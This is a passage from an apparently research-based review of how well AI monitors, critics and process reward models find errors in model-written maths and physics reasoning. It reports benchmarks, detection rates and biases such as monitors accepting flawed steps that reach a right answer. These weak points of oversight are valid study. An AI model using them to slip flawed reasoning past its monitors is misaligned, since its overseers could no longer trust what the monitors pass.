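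|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Open models of 2024, four sets of mathematics problems | Doctoral-level experts | 3.5% to 51.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, competition mathematics | Mathematics graduate students | 50.4% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three frontier models of 2026, physics | Physicists, two models and the lead author | 15.6% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Several models, MATH-500 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | "Extremely low" |

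### Why the estimates disagree

The clearest conflict is between 18.8% on MATH and almost nothing on MATH-500. The gap might come from how hard the problems were for each model. It can't come from the difficulty of the problems themselves, because both sets are from the same collection. If a stronger model reasoned soundly on 95% of these problems and r were 0.2, only about 1% of its right answers would rest on flawed reasoning.

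A lenient judge could also produce a low figure, since Gemini might overlook errors in a solution that ends with the reference answer. The evidence on this is mixed. Mang and colleagues checked Gemini 2.5 Pro against human annotators at spotting right answers with wrong reasoning, and its F1 score was 0.90. Their prompt listed the kinds of flaw to look for, which probably helped. Wang, Wang and colleagues checked their own Gemini judge on a different task, judging written critiques. When it assessed 49 critiques directly, it matched the human labels only 73% of the time.

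A judge would have to miss about nine in ten flawed solutions for a true rate of 18.8% to appear as 2%. That seems like a lot for a judge that did well in Mang and colleagues' test, so better reasoning by newer models probably explains part of the gap. To settle the question, experts would have to label the MATH-500 solutions that Gemini judged.

The definition of a flaw matters more for the gap between the physics result and the 50% that Guo and colleagues found. Guo and colleagues require every step to follow logically from the problem and the earlier steps, and they count gaps and unjustified conclusions as flaws. Yeadon and colleagues require a false statement. The formula above helps to show what this does:

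- In the physics data, s is 55% and r is 22%, because 24 of the 107 flawed traces have right answers.
- In the competition data, s is 40% and r is 67%, because 59 of the 88 solutions with flawed reasoning have right answers.

If the competition data kept its s but had the physics value of r, the flawed share would be about 25%, half of what Guo and colleagues report. A rule that counts gaps as flaws would be expected to give a high r, because a solver who omits a justification may well have the right idea, whereas one who writes a false equation is more likely to get the wrong answer. The stricter rule also lowers s, so this calculation doesn't fully separate the effect of the definition from that of the models' ability.

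The olympiad problems are an extreme case because the answer can be much easier to find than to justify. Suppose a problem asks for every function that satisfies an equation. A model can try a few simple functions and report one that works, but a sound solution also has to show that no other function works.

Wang, Wang and colleagues instead attribute their low rate on mathematics to the number of possible answers, which is so large that invalid reasoning rarely reaches the right one. They contrast this with a task in which a model writes a critique of two replies and picks the better one, so it can often guess correctly. On that task, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques.

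The argument works for blind guesses, but most flawed mathematics solutions are not guesses. A solution can follow the right approach, contain an error that doesn't affect the result, and reach the right answer no matter how many other answers were possible. Omni-MATH problems also generally have many possible answers, yet half of the right answers to them had flawed reasoning.

### Missing reasons and false statements

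Mang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with rewards for final answers only, then had four annotators examine its solutions to see how models get right answers from bad reasoning. They sorted 131 cases of flawed reasoning into six kinds.

The most common flaw, with 34 cases, was an unchecked precondition. For example, a model divides both sides of an equation by x without checking whether x could be zero. The true solution is x = 2, so the division happens to be safe. In another 18 cases, the model assumed something without proving it, such as that the triangle with the largest possible area was equilateral, which was correct. In 21 more, the model tested a few values of n and declared a rule true for all n.

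Mang and colleagues found 21 "miracle steps", their term for correct results that appear without a valid derivation. In one solution, the model had to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy an equation. It tried two pairs, and both failed. It then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without explaining where it came from, and checked it only for n = 1.

One possible explanation is that the model already had some access to the answer. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any written reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flaw. Sixty-four random guesses at an AIME answer would include the correct one about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some answers during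 its early training, but acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. A model might also use cues in the question to narrow down the plausible answers.

The remaining two kinds usually involve an actual mistake. In 15 cases, the error was irrelevant to the question, like the wrong sign in the |x| example. In 22, an invalid method gave the right number by coincidence, as when crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4.

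Of the 131 cases, 94 (72%) were unchecked preconditions, unproven assumptions, hasty generalisations or miracle steps. In many of these, every written statement could be true and only the justification missing. An annotator following Yeadon and colleagues' rules would probably accept a large share of them. The physics count of 24 is therefore lower than it would be under a stricter standard of proof.

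### How much the errors mattered in the physics traces

Yeadon and colleagues sorted their 24 traces with flawed reasoning but correct answers by how the error related to the final answer. In eight, the error occurred in an exploratory part of the solution or the model repaired it before the end. One of these concerned a quantum channel, a mathematical description of how a quantum system changes. The model claimed that a quantity called the Choi rank was one. Several steps later, it calculated the rank as d, the dimension of the system, and reached the correct result without using the false claim.

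Another seven traces contained a false supplementary claim. One question asked for the amplitude of a wave after it passed through a slab of material whose properties changed over time. The model assumed that the wave's wavelength stayed fixed, but the boundary fixes its frequency instead. The error affected the model's description of the wave's phase, which the question didn't ask for, but not the amplitude.

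Seven more had numerical or algebraic errors that left the requested answer unchanged. In one, the model mistakenly put the same extra factor into two separate sums and then combined them. The factor's square was 1, so the error cancelled.

Only two traces lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the question asked which parameters in a model of a violin change when the player fits a mute to the bridge, and whether the last parameter in the relevant group goes up or down. The group was (μ, a₂, f₂), and f₂ is a resonance frequency. The AI model answered "down", which is correct because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency. But its explanation was that the amplitude a₂ decreases, and a₂ is a different parameter that happens to move in the same direction.

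In the other trace, the model counted how many values in a physical spectrum fall below 14. It wrongly concluded that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

In both traces, the question reduced a detailed calculation to a very simple output, either a direction or a small whole number. Many arguments, including bad ones, can lead to the same output. Yeadon and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions to reduce guessing, but part of an exact answer can still be easy to get right by luck.

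This breakdown also shows how much the definition of an error changes the reported rate, even when the traces and labels stay the same:

| Errors that count | Flawed traces | Share of the 154 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| All false statements | 24 | 15.6% |
| Leaving out exploratory and repaired errors | 16 | 10.4% |
| Also leaving out supplementary claims | 9 | 5.8% |
| Only failures of the supporting argument | 2 | 1.3% |

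Two cases are too few to estimate the last rate reliably. Yeadon and colleagues present them as illustrations and don't claim to know how common such cases are.

### Should harmless slips count?

The 15.6% figure may overstate the problem. People also make slips when they work through hard questions, and they often correct them. A reader checking whether an argument supports its conclusion can ignore a false aside or a claim that the solver later replaces. Wang, Yang and colleagues gave their annotators some freedom to ignore such errors, so that the results would focus on substantive flaws.

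The main reason to include harmless slips in a test of error detection is that a monitor can't know in advance which slips are harmless. The false step 2x = −10 does no damage if the question asks for |x|, but it gives the wrong answer if the question asks for x. A monitor that reads the solution while the model is still writing it has to judge the step before seeing its consequences. A monitor with the whole trace can follow the error forward to see what it affects, but it has to find the error first.

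Developers often train new models on solutions selected for their correct answers. Both Guo and colleagues and Wang, Yang and colleagues warn that this lets flawed reasoning into the training data. A model that learns a wrong algebraic rule from a problem where the error cancelled out might get other problems wrong.

This reply is weaker when the model visibly corrects its error. A monitor with the whole trace can detect the correction, and a person reviewing its flags may have little use for a report of the original error. The monitor would be more helpful for deciding whether to trust an answer if it reported both the first false step and whether the conclusion depends on it. Yeadon and colleagues asked their annotators only for the first false step because they considered judgements about an error's later importance less reliable.

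## How well do monitors find errors without being given the answer?

The best monitors catch most flawed solutions when given only the question and the reasoning trace, but many others do little better than chance. Even when a monitor correctly reports an error, it often points to the wrong step. Researchers have tested this mainly on errors that models made naturally rather than planted ones.

### ProcessBench from 2024 to 2026

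At the end of 2024, Zheng and colleagues obtained these F1 scores on ProcessBench, where a monitor has to name the first false step:

| Monitor | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prompted critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
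| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted critic | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

Every monitor in the table did worse on olympiad problems (Omni-MATH) than on grade-school ones (GSM8K). The drop was 11 points for o1-mini, 26 for GPT-4o and 50 for Skywork-PRM-7B. Testing these monitors only on easy problems would therefore have understated the differences between them.

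Prompted critics mostly beat process reward models at first. Pandit and colleagues report that a later process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, narrowed the gap with an average of 78.3.

Recent papers still use ProcessBench, mostly to compare small trained models, and it still clearly separates monitors of this size. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 65.8, presumably the average F1, for a process reward model with 4 billion parameters. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a best average of 40.2 for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained using only final answers as labels.

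Neither paper tests a frontier model on the benchmark, so these comparisons don't show whether it still separates the strongest monitors. It probably has little room left to separate them, because the best score in 2024 was already 88. Some of the remaining 12 points may reflect doubtful labels, since experts often disagreed about the harder problems.

### What small monitors learn from final answers

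Some process reward models may score low because of how developers label their training data. Human step labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd estimated step labels automatically. It took a solution up to a given step, had a model continue it several times, and labelled the step by how often the continuations reached the correct final answer.

This method measures whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is true. In the |x| example, a model that continues from the false step 2x = −10 will probably write x = −5 and then |x| = 5. The answer is correct, so the false step gets a good label. Zheng and colleagues suspect that such cases make many labels wrong on hard problems, where right answers often come with flawed reasoning. They also point out that the labels depend on which model writes the continuations, and so may be wrong for solutions by other models.

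Four results for the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, suggest how much the labels matter. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was:

- 19.9 when Zheng and colleagues simply prompted it to act as a critic
- 27.8 when Jia and colleagues trained it with the Math-Shepherd method
- 40.2 when they trained it with their own method, using only final answers
- 56.5 when Zheng and colleagues trained it on the human step labels in PRM800K

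The training solutions also differed, so the labels may not account for the whole difference between the last two scores.

Jia and colleagues start from the idea that a chain of reasoning is only as good as its weakest link. Their model gives each point in the solution a probability that an error has already occurred, and training combines these into one probability for the whole solution:

- P(solution flawed) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

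Here pₜ is the error probability after step t. The weight wₜ is proportional to e^(pₜ/α), so points with a high error probability count for more, and α controls how much more. Training then adjusts the model to make the combined probability match whether the final answer was wrong.

Jia and colleagues first tried a simpler rule, in which the solution's probability was the highest of the individual probabilities. Because the last point alone was enough to predict the label, the model soon turned into an answer checker, making useful predictions only at the end of the solution and giving trivial values everywhere else. Spreading some weight over all the steps reduced this problem, but the method still treats every right answer as proof that no step was false, which they acknowledge as a source of error.

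Gan and colleagues' model scored 58.3 on ProcessBench when trained with a fifth of the human step labels in PRM800K, 56.2 with outcome labels alone, and 65.8 with both. Outcome labels therefore help a model find false steps, at least alongside some human step labels. Gan and colleagues also used a language model to filter out uncertain outcome labels, which may partly explain why outcome labels worked fairly well on their own.

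### Checking olympiad proofs

Pandit and colleagues released Hard2Verify, a harder test than ProcessBench, in October 2025. Its 80 problems come from ten recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, which contain 1,860 steps. Experts marked 42% of those steps as incorrect.

About 79% of the solutions answer open-ended problems, which usually require a proof. A monitor can't check a proof by comparing a short final answer with one it remembers or works out. By Pandit and colleagues' count, only about 10% of the problems in ProcessBench are open-ended.

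Pandit and colleagues also mark strictly, counting a step as incorrect if it contains a mistake or builds on one. Teachers are often more lenient and give credit for later work that follows correctly from an earlier mistake, a practice called "error carried forward". In the |x| trace, all three steps would be marked incorrect, including the true statement |x| = 5. A monitor that missed the false first step and then checked only whether each later step followed from the one before would get all three wrong. The rule affects only the scores for individual steps, because it doesn't change which error comes first or whether the solution contains one.

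Pandit and colleagues tested 29 monitors on three tasks: judging every step, judging the whole solution, and naming the first error. The table gives Balanced F1 for some of the monitors, including the best and worst on each task.

| Monitor | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
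| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 12.9 | 20.9 | 7.5 |

GPT-5 was good at telling whether a solution contained an error, but it scored 20 points lower on identifying the first error. That score rose to 75.7 when Pandit and colleagues had it label every step and took the first step it marked incorrect as its answer. The same method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 10 points but lowered the scores of several weaker monitors.

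Weak monitors failed mainly by accepting almost everything. GPT-4.1's scores on individual steps imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only about 14% of incorrect ones. When asked directly for the first error, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right step in about 52% of flawed solutions, but it also reported an error in almost half of the error-free ones.

Some monitors score far lower than they did on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and Llama 3.3 70B from 58.0 to 2.5. Harder problems are one likely cause, but stronger models also wrote the solutions, which may make the errors subtler. The labels also count missing justifications as errors. Pandit and colleagues examined the mistakes of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, and repeatedly found that it accepted partial or poorly justified claims. One such solution proved a general claim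 for only a single input, and another left out a necessary case. A monitor that looks only for false statements could score badly on such solutions even if it reads them carefully.

Models have improved since these tests, so the best scores would probably be higher today. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the same 200 solutions and the newer GPT-5.4 mini, but it reports precision and recall instead of Balanced F1, so its results can't simply be added to the table.

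The task remains difficult on a newer proof benchmark, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which asks models to judge model-written proofs, explain their verdicts and locate the errors. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a Balanced F1 of 65.1 when its explanation and error location also had to agree with the experts'. Scores were substantially higher when only the verdicts counted, because a model can reject a bad proof for the wrong reason. As on Hard2Verify, the main weakness was failing to reject invalid proofs.

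### Eight monitors on physics solutions

Yeadon and colleagues tested more recent monitors, including two frontier models of 2026. These are the answer-blind results:

| Monitor | Traces flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.5% | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.6% | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 | 0.514 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.0% | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 | 0.536 |
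| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 | 0.570 |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.3% | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 | 0.642 |
| Kimi K3 | 23.2% | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 | 0.702 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.0% | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 | 0.901 |

The eight monitors have a mean balanced accuracy of 0.637, with a 95% interval of 0.605 to 0.666 that reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions. This mean doesn't represent any of the monitors well, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 score far higher than the other six, which average about 0.58. The individual scores are therefore more useful than the mean for choosing a monitor.

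Which of the top two monitors is better depends on how a user weighs missed errors against false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught slightly more flawed traces than Fable 5, but it flagged 18% of clean ones, compared with 4% for Fable 5. Both missed about a quarter of the flawed traces.

Three monitors had a balanced accuracy between 0.525 and 0.540, close to chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged nearly every trace, while Qwen2.5-72B passed most of them, so a stricter or more lenient prompt would not be enough to fix the monitors. All three monitors' AUCs were also close to 0.5, so their confidence scores carried little information about which traces were flawed.

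Kimi K3's result probably understates its ability. Yeadon and colleagues set its thinking to low to save money, and its provider required a setting that makes the output more random. They say its score shouldn't count as a measure of what the model can do. Its AUC of 0.702 is also noticeably higher than its balanced accuracy, which suggests it would have done better with a lower threshold for reporting an error.

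A monitor's tendency to accept or reject solutions can change between tests. Llama 3.3 70B passed almost every clean solution when it looked for the first error on Hard2Verify, but it flagged 46% of the clean physics traces. The two tests differ in subject, labels and prompt. The physics prompt repeats the instruction to locate the first false step, which might encourage the monitor to report one. Anyone using a monitor on a new task would therefore need to measure its false alarms again.

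### Right verdict, wrong step

The eight physics monitors were much worse at finding the error than at reporting that one existed. Across the 107 flawed traces and all eight monitors, the results were:

- 26.1% of the time, the monitor named the first false step
- 20.9% of the time, it named a later step
- 14.7% of the time, it named an earlier step
- 38.3% of the time, it named no step, nearly always because it passed the trace

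The monitors named a step in about 62% of cases, but it was the right one in only about 42% of those. A flag after the first error can still be useful. In the example where a body falls from height R, a monitor that missed the wrong height in step 2 might find the separate mistake in step 7, which makes the answer wrong. A flag before the first error is harder to defend because the flagged step is labeled correct. The monitor gets credit for detection only because the trace contains an error elsewhere.

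Counting near misses (flags one step off) as correct leaves the chance-corrected skill score at about 0.20, because random flags also become more likely to count as correct.

If the flawed step is in the middle of a ten-step trace, a random flag has a 10% chance of hitting it and a 30% chance of falling within one step of it. Based on the reported scores, random flags across all the flawed traces would hit the exact step about 8% of the time and fall within one step about 21% of the time.

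When monitors flag the wrong step, only about 31% of their flags are next to the labelled step, compared with about 25% for random flags that miss the exact step. Some of the monitors' mistakes are probably near misses, but chance would produce almost as many.

### Longer chains of thought

The solutions in these tests are short compared with the full reasoning of many current models. ProcessBench and Hard2Verify solutions average fewer than ten steps. The physics traces are slightly longer, but the prompt called for a complete solution in numbered steps. A reasoning model can think at length before writing such a solution, and that thinking may contain more false starts and corrections.

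*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduced DeltaBench, which tests critics and process reward models on long chains of thought from models that resemble OpenAI's o1. The paper warns that labelling these chains is expensive and partly subjective, and that a fixed collection may become outdated as models change. Labels are also likely to be less reliable for long chains with many abandoned approaches, which were the main source of disagreement among the physics annotators.

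Corrections also complicate how a monitor should score a long chain. Many process reward models treat everything after the first error as invalid. Gan and colleagues instead estimate two probabilities at each step. The break probability is the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and the repair probability is the chance that it fixes an existing one:

- P(sound now) = P(sound before) × (1 − break) + P(unsound before) × repair

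Suppose the reasoning so far has a 20% chance of being sound, and the next step has a 10% chance of breaking sound reasoning and a 70% chance of repairing flawed reasoning. The chance that the reasoning is sound then rises to 74%. When Gan and colleagues removed repairs from the model, its score fell by 1.3 points on ProcessBench and by 3.3 points on a task where it chose which partial solutions to continue. On ProcessBench, a monitor only has to find the earliest error, so it gains little from noticing that a later step corrected that error.

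### Why some monitors do better

Monitors clearly do worse on harder problems, although the effect of difficulty is hard to isolate because harder problems also have longer solutions and less certain labels. The decline seems to be mostly in detecting errors, because accepting sound solutions is easier. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that a prompted model's accuracy on flawed solutions in ProcessBench was fairly low, and declined further on the harder problem sets.

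Monitors may struggle because they can't solve the problems they check. When Pandit and colleagues ranked the prompted critics on Hard2Verify, the order roughly matched how well the models solve very hard mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that checking may require some solving ability. This is plausible, but stronger solvers also tend to be newer and better at many other things, so we can't tell from the ranking which ability matters.

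A monitor that can solve a problem could also find errors by comparing its own answer with the one it is checking, without being any better at following the argument. This shortcut is more useful on ProcessBench and the physics traces than on olympiad proofs, which often have no short answer to compare.

Some evidence shows that a model can be good at solving problems without being good at checking solutions. On ProcessBench, the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct had an average F1 of 45.5, compared with 61.2 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. *AdvancedMathBench* also concludes that stronger general reasoning does not necessarily make a model better at verifying proofs.

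Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. On most problems, the models judged a larger share of the steps accurately than they had written correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that checking tends to be easier than solving.

But a model can do well on this comparison while catching few errors. Suppose it writes ten steps and six are correct. If it then marks all ten as correct, it agrees with the experts on six, so its accuracy is 60% at both solving and checking. Catching just one error without raising a false alarm would make it appear better at checking. Claude Sonnet 4 did well by this measure even though it accepted most steps from every model. The result therefore doesn't show that a weak model can reliably check a stronger one.

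Familiarity with the subject may matter as much as general ability. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses 21 research-level proofs that experts had judged valid or invalid. Some of the invalid proofs present unfamiliar, false mathematics in a rigorous-looking form, and these easily deceived the model. The sample is too small to show how common this weakness is.

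Monitors find errors better when they reason for longer. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its Balanced F1 on individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. The smaller gpt-oss-20B improved from 59.7 to 70.9. Majority voting over up to 16 quick attempts by the smaller model made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a solution is a sequential task, so one longer check works better than many quick ones. Voting also can't remove a mistake the model makes in most of its attempts, such as accepting a gap in a proof.

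Detection also depends on which model made the error. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors more easily when Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solution writers, had made them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both did worst on Gemini's errors. Gemini's result could mean that models tend to miss the kinds of errors they make, but since GPT-5 also did worst on these errors, they may simply have been harder to spot.

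The physics study found no clear sign of such blind spots. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 8 percentage points lower on its own flawed traces than on those of other models. Fable 5's recall was 7 points higher on traces by Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model. Neither difference was statistically significant, but Yeadon and colleagues note that their sample was large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

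## Does a correct conclusion hide errors from a monitor that was given no answer?

A correct conclusion can hide errors from a monitor that was given no answer, but the size of the effect is uncertain. When researchers damage the reasoning in a solution and leave its correct answer in place, strong models often give the solution full marks. The correct answer explains some of these failures. Others probably come from the type of damage, because models tend to deduct no marks for missing and misplaced steps.

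Sun and colleagues describe an "answer confirmation bias", a monitor's tendency to accept invalid steps because they lead to an answer it judges correct. This can happen even without a reference answer, because the monitor can work out an answer itself.

An earlier study, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), listed "fallacy oversight" among twelve biases of language models that act as judges. Ye and colleagues had six models choose the better of two answers to mathematics and science questions, then choose again after faulty logic was introduced. The models kept the same preference in 91.7% to 98.5% of cases, which the researchers counted as resistance to the bias. The effect therefore looked small, but choosing between two answers differs from judging whether one solution is sound. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reran the twelve tests on newer judges.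 Averaged over all the biases, the median language-model judge of 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, against 8.7 for GPT-4o, so newer judges are not less biased in general.

### Right answers with inserted flaws

Sun and colleagues built 1,001 flawed solutions with right answers. They started from sound solutions to problems in GSM8K, MATH and the matching parts of ProcessBench, added one of four flaws to each, and checked the results by hand.

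| Flaw | How the researchers made it | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Remove a fact from the question, so the solution relies on information that nobody supplied | 258 |
| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in a random order | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | Delete an essential step | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Have Gemini 3 Flash write a confident solution that asserts the answer instead of deriving it | 256 |

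They also made two control sets of 861 solutions each. One contains the original sound solutions, and the other contains solutions that Gemini 3 Flash wrote with a plausible reasoning error and a wrong answer. A monitor can do well on both just by working out the answer and comparing it with the solution's answer.

Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 means entirely correct. The prompt instructed them to grade strictly on the validity of the reasoning and included six graded examples. Any grade below 3 counts as detecting the flaw, even if the model lowered the grade for another reason, so the scores may overstate how often the models found the flaw.

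The models also solved the original problems, and 195 people did a smaller version of the same tasks:

| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | At least 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Giving sound solutions full marks | 90.5% to 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Marking down flawed solutions with wrong answers | 97.4% to 99.9% | 80.3% |
| Marking down flawed solutions with right answers | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

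OpenAI's o1 scored lowest on flawed solutions with right answers, at 25.2%. GPT-5 scored 51.6%, DeepSeek R1 53.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. Newer models generally did better, but Fable 5 still gave full marks to about one in six of these solutions.

The models caught most of the circular solutions, but many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all of them did poorly when a step was missing. They also did worse on MATH problems than on the easier GSM8K problems.

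Gemini's writing style doesn't explain the gap. A recognisable style could have made the wrong-answer set easier, so Sun and colleagues had Gemini write 240 new wrong-answer solutions that imitated the style of the originals. Five models still caught 89% to nearly 100% of them.

### How people compare

The human participants were adults in the United States with at least a secondary education. Each solved three GSM8K problems and graded nine solutions, using the same rubric and examples as the models. The researchers paid them $10, plus 10 cents for each correct item.

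People scored 6.3 percentage points lower when grading flawed solutions with right answers than when solving problems, while GPT-5 scored more than 40 points lower. Sun and colleagues conclude that the gap between producing and evaluating reasoning is large in models and small in people.

This comparison makes people look somewhat better at grading than they were. They marked down 17% of the sound solutions, so some of their success on the flawed ones came from grading more harshly overall. Balanced accuracy corrects for this. For sound solutions and flawed ones with right answers, it is about 79% for people, 71% to 74% for GPT-5, and 87% to 90% for Fable 5. People also graded only grade-school problems, whereas the models' averages include harder ones.

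People spent less time grading than solving, but the models wrote more text when they graded flawed solutions with right answers than when they solved the problems. Sun and colleagues take the extra text as a sign that this kind of grading is hard for models. It also suggests that the models do more than solve the problem and compare answers, since that should take little more text than solving it.

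Psychologists have long known that people judge arguments partly by their conclusions. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, asked people whether a conclusion followed from two premises. One argument ran: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true in real life, but it doesn't follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. Across their experiments, people accepted the conclusions at these rates:

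| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 89% | 56% |
| **Invalid argument** | 71% | 10% |

People accepted 71% of invalid arguments when they found the conclusion believable and 10% when they didn't, an effect psychologists call belief bias. The models in the grading study show a similar pattern. For example, o1 gave full marks to 75% of flawed solutions with right answers, while none of the nine models gave full marks to more than 2.6% of those with wrong answers.

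The people in the grading study were only slightly more lenient when the answer was right, giving full marks to 25.5% of flawed solutions with right answers and 19.7% of those with wrong answers. One likely reason is that they had no belief about the answer in advance. Everyone knows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but a person has to do some arithmetic to know how many toy trucks a boy owns. A model can do that arithmetic almost immediately, so it may already have a firm belief about the answer when it starts checking the solution.

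People reading a model's reasoning do react to a conclusion they disagree with. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants looked for errors in chains of thought about moral questions. They reported more errors when the model's verdict differed from the benchmark's, including in chains that had none. They also detected omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts. In the grading study, people did little better than chance on solutions with a missing step.

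### What the graders wrote

Sun and colleagues used three methods to find out whether the right answer causes the models' failures. They began with the graders' written reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted it into independent solving and step tracing, and also labelled how each grader treated the flaw:

- Blind endorsement: the grader misses the flaw completely.
- Forced rationalisation: the grader notices something odd but invents a reason to accept it.
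- Strict rejection: the grader identifies the flaw and takes off marks.

The graders often solved the problem themselves, whether the flawed solution's answer was right or wrong. When the answer was right, they often went on to endorse or rationalise the flawed steps, but they mostly didn't rationalise them when it was wrong.

In one example, a boy has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. A circular solution cites a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states the correct answer, 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. It credited the solution with the equation t + 2t = 60, which the solution does not contain, and dismissed the invented principle as unnecessary terminology.

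That verdict is generous but not absurd. The solution correctly states that 20 is the only number that gives 60 when added to its double, which is enough to establish the answer. Cases like this show how hard it is to write an argument that mentions the right facts but proves nothing.

Any link between solving first and missing the flaw is also partly built into the labels. The instructions to Claude Haiku defined independent solving as working out the answer, matching it with the student's, and then glossing over the student's reasoning. This definition excludes a grader that solved the problem first and then checked every step carefully. A grader can also miss the flaw without solving first, since GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in the toy-truck example was labelled as step tracing.

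Written reasoning may also fail to reflect how a model reached its answer, and for some commercial models the researchers had only a summary of that reasoning. They therefore examined the internals of four open models, gpt-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3.

### Reading validity from a model's activations

As a language model reads text, each of its layers turns the text into lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict some property of the text from these numbers. Here the property is whether the reasoning is valid:

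- P(valid) = σ(w · h + b)

The list h holds the activations at the last token (word or part of a word) of the solution, just before the model starts grading. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe predicts well on new solutions, the activations contain information about validity that is easy to read out.

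Sun and colleagues trained the probe on sound solutions that the model had accepted and flawed ones it had rejected. For gpt-oss-20B, the probe correctly classified about 89% of new solutions from these two groups. The probe's accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. They conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of invalid reasoning.

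A simpler explanation for this drop is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the validity of the reasoning. In the training data, the reasoning was valid exactly when the model accepted the solution. A probe that predicted the verdict would do well on the two training groups and fail by definition on wrongly accepted solutions.

The researchers partly addressed this by training another probe on all three groups. For gpt-oss-20B, its accuracy on the wrongly accepted solutions was still near chance. But the average conceals large differences between flaws. When they compared this kind of probe with the models' own verdicts for each flaw, they found:

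| | Shuffled: model | Shuffled: probe | Missing step: model | Missing step: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 22.8% | 84.0% | 41.1% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.2% | 84.1% | 13.7% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.0% | 92.5% | 37.5% | 70.0% |

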